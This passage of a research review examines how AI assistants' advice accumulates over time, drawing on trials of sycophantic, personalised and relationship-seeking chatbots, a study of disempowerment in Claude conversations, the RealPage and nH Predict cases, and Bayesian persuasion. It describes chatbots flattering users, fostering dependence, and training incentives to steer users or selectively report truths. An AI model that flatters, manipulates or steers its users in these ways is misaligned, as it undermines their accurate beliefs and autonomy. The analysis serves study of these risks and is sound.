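Some people were also randomly assigned to talk to a version of GPT-4o that had personal information about them, which raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a memory of hundreds of conversations might have a larger effect. People also followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, but they chose their own problems, so the stakes were not randomly assigned.

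The advice did not leave people better off. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and at the follow-up the groups did not detectably differ. By then, about 6% to 8% of people in every group had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, so the advice did not seem to cause that kind of harm. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who were already ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

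### Chatbots and friends as advisers

Repeatedly asking a chatbot for advice might also change whom people turn to for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants in three randomly assigned groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no conversations. The conversations were about situations where agreement could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep.

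Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic version weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) compared with the neutral version. People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, and they were no less humble about their own opinions.

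Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made human company look worse by comparison. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the effects because it rests on a correlation.

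The baseline probably makes the effects look larger than they would be for an ordinary assistant. Language models tend to be somewhat sycophantic by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers. An assistant with no special instructions would presumably fall somewhere between the neutral and sycophantic versions. But people may seek out agreement if they can. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

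In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied personalisation instead of agreement. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no personal information. For another, it had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

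People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.15 points. They also rated it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Closeness did not differ detectably between the three groups, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. Random assignment supports the finding about personalisation, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The topic also changed daily, which may explain some of the change between sessions, and the analysis left out the roughly 10% of people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less.

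By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the groups, comfort with asking people had fallen since the start. In the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, perhaps because a chatbot that draws on a long file of facts seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. Only the difference for experts was statistically significant.

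Personalisation could also put people off at first. After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than the group without. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found the chatbot's knowledge of them intrusive. But the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the instruction to personalise its answers may have been the problem.

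### Attachment to companion chatbots

Some systems go beyond agreement and behave like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added or subtracted a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for example by joking, expressing feelings or claiming experiences of its own. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model that either could or could not access their earlier chats.

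Versions that sought a relationship made people feel about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided one. They also made people feel about 10 points more understood and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness. As in the Google DeepMind study, access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

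Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants came to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, which may be an early sign of dependence but is not a diagnosis. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. The statistical evidence for that difference was fairly weak (p = 0.025, one-sided).

Relationship-seeking versions increased attachment but had no detectable effect on combined measures of emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD).

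A smaller trial with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, found less attachment. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

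Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who responded had kept using the chatbot after the study, compared with 62% of the players for the games. This suggests that a companion chatbot doesn't easily become a habit for people who didn't choose it. But word games are a demanding comparison, because many people play them every day for years. The trial also had fewer than 80 people in each group, which gave it only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction.

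Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. This is a correlation between two sets of opinions that the same people gave about the same chatbot.

### Loneliness and well-being

Findings on whether chatbots relieve loneliness depend partly on when researchers measure it and what they compare chatbots with. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student reported lower loneliness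 afterwards, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a much larger experiment, from the research network CESifo, that tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. It found that people might feel better about a chatbot conversation and still end up lonelier. A sample that large can reveal very small effects, so the average person may not have become much lonelier.

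These results can all be true. A conversation may improve someone's mood for an hour without changing how lonely they feel two weeks later. Talking to a chatbot may also be better than sitting alone but worse than texting a classmate.

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being with an AI coach. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get access to the app or join a waiting list, and asked those with access to use it at least twice a week for six weeks. By the end, students with access reported more positive feelings than those without (0.33 SD). Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness declined in the waiting-list group but not among students with access. The app had no significant effect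 on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who receive something new may feel better whatever it contains. Flourish also encourages users to do things away from the screen, such as complimenting someone, so the conversations may not have caused the gains. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares in it. Most of the effects only narrowly reached statistical significance. Still, they are mostly in the same direction and suggest that regular use of a chatbot can do some good if its design directs people towards one another.

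### Assigned use and chosen use

Reports that heavy chatbot users are lonelier or more dependent usually compare people who chose how much to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of comparison with a randomised experiment. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the latest version of the paper, none of these assignments significantly affected outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

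The second result does not show that heavier use caused the harm. Suppose the woman who asks ten questions a day goes through a break-up. She might talk to the assistant for an hour every evening because she is lonely, or she might become lonelier because those hours replace evenings with friends. The break-up could also cause both the heavier use and the loneliness. Randomising the type of chatbot cannot show which explanation is right, because each person still decides how long to talk.

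The links were also weak. Guingrich and Graziano, summarising an earlier version, put them between 0.03 and 0.06 on a standardised scale, which would make time spent with the chatbot a very poor guide to how lonely any one person was. They also note that Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks could reflect something else in people's lives.

But finding no effect from assignment doesn't prove that heavy use is safe. A trial of five minutes' use a day provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly offering some heavy users help or money to cut down and comparing them with the rest.

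Researchers may also be measuring the wrong kind of dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. On existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from addiction research, these 74 did not score as dependent. Participants described dependence as using AI constantly, wanting to be efficient and habitually handing over tasks, and some had noticed their abilities weakening. This description fits a user with many small practical questions better than someone in love with a chatbot, and trials of companion chatbots would mostly miss it.

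### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Trials use volunteers and set topics. To see what happens in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill does not count by itself. The ratings cover three kinds of potential harm, which might look like this if the woman were asking about her manager:

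- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms her mistaken belief that he is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she asks whether he is a bad person, and adopts the assistant's verdict in place of her own.
- **Action distortion:** the assistant writes her resignation letter, and she sends it without asking herself whether she wants to leave.

The most common severe problem, potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Sharma and colleagues also counted conditions that could make harm more likely, such as treating the assistant as an authority. The most common was user vulnerability, which was severe in about one in 300 conversations.

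If each of the woman's 10,000 questions were a separate, typical conversation, a rate below one in 1,000 would mean that fewer than ten had severe potential for reality distortion. The number is probably much lower for most people, because such conversations are concentrated in certain subjects and presumably among certain users.

The ratings usually concern what a conversation could lead to, because the researchers could seldom see what happened next. But some users came back and said they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

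Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain the increase. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot. A company that trained its assistant to earn immediate approval might therefore make such conversations more common.

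Privacy rules restricted the researchers to one conversation at a time, which is the main limit on what their study can show about accumulation. They argue that small instances compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances shaped by those beliefs and may not notice. This is plausible, but they could not test it without following the same people over time.

### From weeks to years

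In the randomised studies, chatbots changed people's relationship with the chatbot more than the rest of their lives. People became more attached to friendly systems and more willing to consult agreeable ones. Effects on loneliness, social life and mental health were usually small or undetectable, apart from the gains in the student app trial.

An effect has grown only if the gap between randomly assigned groups has widened. Changes in people's answers over the weeks aren't enough to show this. Across four trials, some gaps widened, while others narrowed or stayed level.

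| Trial | Length | Gaps that widened | Gaps that narrowed or did not widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Personal details people shared, with memory versus without | Closeness to the chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Feeling understood by the chatbot | Preference for the chatbot over friends as an adviser |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Sadness when conversations ended; reliance among those discussing personal matters | How engaging people found a relationship-seeking chatbot |
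| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Positive feelings, belonging and resilience | Negative feelings |

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People also found relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot more engaging, but that difference shrank from 11 points to 4 over the same month. A one-day trial would have underestimated the first effect and overestimated the second.

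The preference for a sycophantic adviser, by contrast, appeared early and then held steady for the rest of the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether it would grow over months or years. Because the preference levelled off so quickly, it may be a reaction to the chatbot people were using at the time, and might disappear if they switched to another.

Extrapolating any of these trends over several years would be unwise. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all of Kirk and colleagues' groups. At that rate, anyone would pass the top of a 100-point scale within a year. Much of the rise also came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot.

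Short trials are better at ruling out large, rapid effects than small, persistent ones. Four weeks is less than 3% of the 1,000 days in which the woman receives her 10,000 answers. Suppose an assistant reduced her satisfaction with her friends by 0.01 SD every four weeks. No trial of this size could detect that change in a month, but if none of the reductions faded, they would add up to about 0.36 SD after 1,000 days, nearly twice the effect of the sycophantic chatbot. If they faded as fast as persuasion did in the eight-week opinion experiment, the total would never become noticeable.

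Some consequences also need more than a month to appear. A person who finds her friends slightly less satisfying may see them just as often for the next three weeks, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did. None of these trials ran long enough to measure whether she still calls them after two years or has stayed in the job she kept asking about.

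## Organisations that follow thousands of routine recommendations

The trials of personal advice measured changes in what people thought, felt or chose to do. An organisation can change what it does without anyone in it changing their mind. For example, the manufacturer's purchasing desk sends out an order even if the clerk who approves it has no opinion of the supplier.

### How advice becomes routine

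At first, the clerk might compare each recommendation with the supplier she would have picked. Suppose the firm then connects the assistant to its ordering software, so that the form opens with the recommended supplier already filled in. She can accept it with one click. To choose another supplier, she has to enter a reason, which is rarely worth the trouble for a £60 box of screws, and for larger orders she also has to ask her supervisor.

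A purchasing clerk's manager can't judge 2,000 orders a year but can easily count how often each clerk departs from the software's recommendations. Once the manager has that count, following the recommendations is safer for the clerk. If a supplier delivers late, people blame the software if it recommended the supplier and the clerk if she made her own choice. She may then accept recommendations she thinks are slightly wrong.

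Each order also adds to the firm's record of a supplier's punctuality. That record is long for a supplier with 300 past deliveries and almost empty for one with four, so an assistant that ranks suppliers by proven reliability will tend to favour the one the firm already uses. This resembles the urn, except that the early winner gains better evidence of its reliability as well as more orders.

Finally, people lose the knowledge they would need to disagree with the system's recommendations. A clerk who used to phone firms regularly knew which ones had spare capacity and which were cutting corners. After two years without those calls, she knows much less, and her successor may never have learned these things.

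A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skills can weaken within months. It examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a common precancerous type in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and about 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

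Organisations also have protections that most individuals lack, such as auditors, competitive tenders and finance directors who worry about relying on one supplier, but these help only if somebody looks at the recommendations as a whole.

### The purchasing desk over two years

Suppose one packaging supplier starts with 20% of the desk's orders. Each week, the assistant's advice moves 0.5% of the remaining orders, meaning those that still go elsewhere, to that supplier. After n weeks, its share is:

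share = 1 − 0.8 × 0.995ⁿ

The share is 38% after one year, passes half in week 94 and reaches about 53% after two years. It changes most in the first week, by 0.4 percentage points. With forty orders a week, that is about a sixth of one order, far less than the usual week-to-week variation.

The weekly changes shrink because fewer orders remain to be moved, but they are all in the same direction and nothing reverses them. This corresponds to complete retention in the earlier drift model.

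Nobody at the firm decided to depend on one supplier, and there may be good reasons for each order. The assistant's influence may not account for the whole rise of 33 points. If the clerks would have reached 40% with the same supplier anyway, the assistant's influence is 13 points.

### Rent recommendations from RealPage

The best-documented real case is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage pricing algorithm for nearly one in four American rentals in apartment buildings.

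Two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The department's August 2024 announcement of its lawsuit quoted a RealPage executive as telling a landlord that competitors' data could point to "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day".

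The government alleged that accepting a recommendation was easier and quicker than declining it. RealPage also encouraged landlords to switch on "auto-accept", a setting that applied recommended prices automatically, and its pricing advisers acted as a check on property managers who wanted to depart from those prices. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords used its recommendations less than half the time.

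Some features allegedly biased the recommendations upwards. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and would go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose market conditions justify raising a rent by $40 half the time and cutting it by $40 the other half. If the software limits every cut to $20 but allows the full increase, the average change is a rise of $10. Each recommendation could look like a reasonable response to the market, and the bias would appear only in the average.

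The settlement targets this lean. RealPage must let prices go below the floor by the same percentage as they can go above the ceiling, and each landlord must set that percentage. The company may not impede overrides or reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and landlords must configure auto-accept individually. With limited exceptions, RealPage can't use competitors' confidential data to generate a recommendation, and data for training its models must be at least 12 months old. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four. A monitor checks compliance for the first three years.

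A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV) or pay damages (Rico, 2025). In a separate *Final Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina barred Greystar, a large landlord, from using commercial software that requires or pays it to accept recommended rents.

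Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling companies deny the allegations, and Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, states that the court did not decide who was right. Several states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage and argue that the federal settlement does not affect those claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

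### How much the software raised rents

Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports that White House economists put it at an average of $70 a month for each apartment in buildings that used such algorithms, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. This estimate covers only the effect of landlords coordinating their prices and leaves out any benefit from prices that follow the market more closely.

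*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with pricing software charged less than other landlords in downturns and more in recoveries, so renters sometimes gained. But a model in which users of the same software maximised their combined profit fitted the prices better than one in which they competed. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that maximising combined profit added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

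Slides on the same research, also from February 2026, give $53 instead of $25, which shows how much the figure depends on modelling choices. In the slides, Calder-Wang and Kim caution that their results are not forensic evidence of collusion. Sharing information can change the prices landlords charge even if they don't collude, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two explanations in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

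The alleged harm came from the recommendations' combined effect. A landlord who raises one rent by $25 may lose the tenant to a cheaper building nearby, but this is much less likely if that building's prices come from the same software. But the recommendations added up mainly across many landlords, and the harm fell on renters, so the case is only indirect evidence that routine advice can damage the organisation that follows it. It is better evidence of how defaults, extra steps and advisers can turn a recommendation into a firm's ordinary practice.

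### nH Predict and care after hospital

Older patients in the United States often need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth, a large insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and used the tool for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal health insurance for older people.

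In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that the patients' policies covered, and that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. A similar lawsuit against another insurer, Humana, followed in December 2023.

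The strongest evidence of pressure to follow the tool comes from the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each employee's average, an employee would have to offset one patient's extra week with shorter stays for others, and no single patient's file would show the reason for those shorter stays.

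UnitedHealth's health services arm, Optum, disputes this account. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both descriptions could be partly true, because managers can treat a number as a target even when it is labelled a guide.

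In October 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of its reviews. Nobody could have discovered that doubling from one patient's refusal. But the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, since other rules and the mix of patients could also have changed.

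No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used the tool unlawfully. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case could go ahead on behalf of a larger class of patients. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

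If the allegations are true, much of the harm came from single decisions. One wrong refusal can send a frail patient home too early, and a doctor who examined that patient could recognise the mistake. The totals matter because they can show whether staff were judging each patient or following a target.

The tool could also affect its own future predictions. Suppose staff ended every stay 1% earlier than projected, and the developer then retrained the tool on those shorter stays. After ten rounds of this, a 20-day projection would fall to about 18 days, although each stay had ended within 1% of its projection. No public evidence shows that this happened with nH Predict, but any organisation that trains a tool on decisions the tool has influenced should check for it.

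### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

RealPage's software and nH Predict produce numbers, whereas a language model can advise a business on almost anything. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which they gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4.

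The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But the assistant made results nearly 10% worse for entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing poorly at the start, and may have improved them by more than 15% for those whose businesses were doing well. The two effects differed by over 0.20 standard deviations.

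An average can easily hide effects like these. If half the businesses lose 10% and the other half gain 15%, the average gain is only 2.5%, which is hard to detect when small businesses' income varies so much. Splitting a sample also makes each estimate less certain, and the gain for stronger businesses is less certain than the loss for weaker ones.

The difference seemed to come from which advice the two groups chose to implement, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. Cutting prices, for example, might help a shop with healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs. A good business owner may be better at judging whether the advice suits her shop.

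The trial measured the combined result of five months of advice, so it can't show whether a few bad decisions or many small ones caused the harm. Similar advice was associated with gains for some businesses and losses for others, which suggests that the harm was not visible in the answers alone. No manager required these owners to follow the assistant, so routine advice can harm an organisation even without targets or auto-accept.

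Language models can also improve routine decisions inside a larger organisation. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during visits and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered.

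At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved about as often as those without it would have. That rate fell by roughly half after Penda coached its staff and tracked how they used the tool. Tracking compliance can therefore make good advice more effective, as well as making bad advice harder to resist.

### When staff override the advice

The main objection to worries about routine advice is that staff often ignore it. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found that judges departed from that default in more than two-thirds of such cases. The law's effects on bail also faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

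Employees with less authority than a judge can also resist recommendations. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

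These staff had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. That probably matters more than a formal right to override. The purchasing clerk has the same right, but once she has stopped phoning other suppliers, she has little reason to think any particular recommendation is wrong. The consequences for her also matter, because she has to keep within 1% of a projection and a Kentucky judge did not.

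Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a system that recommended which products to stock. The overrides reduced profits on average, but they increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, for which past data are a poorer guide. A firm that banned overrides would have lost that benefit.

Override rates are also a poor measure of influence. Suppose a property manager would have raised a rent by $10 without the software. The software recommends a $50 increase, and she chooses $40. The firm would record an override, even though the software added $30 to the increase. If she had already planned to raise the rent by $50, the firm would record an acceptance, even though the software had no influence. RealPage's statement that landlords used its recommendations less than half the time therefore doesn't show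 how much the software affected rents.

For an organisation that follows advice for years, the direction of the overrides matters as much as their number. To stop a steady lean towards one supplier, staff have to move orders away from that supplier, because random overrides will not correct it. The table below extends the purchasing example by supposing that the clerks move a fixed part of the favoured supplier's orders elsewhere each week.

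| Part of the supplier's orders moved away each week | Share after one year | Share after two years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 53% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 39% | 50% |
| 1% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Moving 2% of the supplier's orders would hold its share at 20%. At the start, that is only eight of its roughly 400 orders a year, multiplied by the number of weeks each change lasts, so modest but persistent resistance would be enough. The clerks are unlikely to resist that much by accident, because they will probably object only to large or unusual orders and approve the screws and cartons, which make up most of the 2,000 recommendations.

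## Whether accurate answers to a person's own questions can be steering

The purchasing desk could come to depend on one supplier even if it chose every question itself and every answer was accurate. Some people would say that the assistant can't have steered the desk in that case, because it only told the desk what it wanted to know. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Steering requires an outcome that the system, its training or its operator favours.
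2. An accurate answer to a freely asked question serves only the aim of the person who asked it.
3. If no single answer favours an outcome, the sum of the answers doesn't favour one either.

If all three are true, accurate answers to a person's own questions can never steer, however many there are.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. The paper notes that bioethicists have usually considered rational persuasion permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. But it points out that rational persuasion can cause harm when people lack important information. For example, someone might follow good advice about a nutritious meal for a child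 without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The paper adds that long interactions with an AI system allow persuasion in steps too small to notice.

### Outcomes that training favours

Steering, as defined here, requires a favoured outcome. That requirement is worth keeping because, without it, the definition would also cover the urn that happened to settle on a northern supplier and a wet week that put someone off moving to Manchester.

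Training can favour an outcome that no person chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as having an incentive to change people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Training on approval, clicks or viewing time can create this incentive even if the designers only wanted a useful product.

The period over which training counts rewards also affects whether a system learns to change its users. If training scores each answer separately, it doesn't reward a change in the user that brings benefits only next year. If it scores how long people keep their subscriptions, it may reward changing those people gradually. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which can't make anyone addicted in a single step but might do so over many.

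An incentive to steer users doesn't prove that a system steers them, because the system may never learn to act on it. A system can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, without being rewarded for influencing people. What a company trained its assistant to do is therefore useful evidence, but someone still has to examine how the assistant behaves.

### Choosing among true answers

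The premise that an accurate answer serves only the asker is true of many everyday questions. If the woman who asks ten questions a day wants to know when the last bus leaves, there is only one correct time to give her.

Accurate answers can still steer a person when a question has many true answers. Suppose a woman asks an assistant which evening classes fit her shifts, and it names three of the twelve that do. It could have named any of 220 different sets of three, all of them accurate. If she has said that she hates maths, that rules out some of these sets, but if she wants "something interesting", that rules out almost none. The selection then depends on something else, such as how often websites mention each class or which suggestions earlier users rated highly. This may be innocent, but the accuracy of the answer doesn't guarantee that it is.

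A user's question may not be entirely her own, since an assistant can suggest questions and control which options she sees. Choosing which truths to report can mislead even an ideal reasoner who believes the choice is impartial, as the example of the chatbot restricted to true facts shows.

### How an honest prosecutor doubles the convictions

Someone might reply that an adviser who reports everything it finds, to a person who knows how it works, could not steer that person. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it could. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (In a tie, the model assumes that she does what the prosecutor prefers.)

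The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to produce convictions.

With no investigation, she would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

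| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief that the defendant is guilty | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although only 30 are guilty. She has made no error of reasoning. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, so a study that measured only average beliefs would find no influence. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases, which is no better than if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone.

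The same arithmetic could apply to purchasing. Suppose one supplier is the best choice for 30% of the desk's 2,000 orders a year, and the desk buys from it whenever the evidence makes it at least 50% likely to be the best. With perfect information, the desk would place 600 orders with that supplier. An assistant that chose which comparisons to run so as to favour the supplier could raise this to 1,200, even if it truthfully reported every result.

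Kamenica and Gentzkow's result also shows a limit on this kind of influence. The judge's beliefs have to average 30%, and she convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so she can't convict more than 30/50, or 60%, of defendants. If she required 90% certainty, she would convict at most 33%. Splitting the investigation into a thousand small reports wouldn't raise either limit, even if she convicted as soon as her belief was high enough. A user who understands how an assistant selects its evidence, and who demands strong evidence before acting, therefore has real protection on any one decision.

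Few users are in the judge's position. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as one about people who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. If the judge misunderstood the investigation, the limit on the prosecutor's influence would disappear. The prosecutor could truthfully report positive results from a test that is positive for everyone, and a judge who believed the test was reliable would convict every defendant.

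The example shows that an adviser who favours an outcome can pursue it without saying anything false. It doesn't prove that any real assistant steers its users, because the prosecutor's desire for convictions is a premise of the example.

### Accurate history summaries and political opinions

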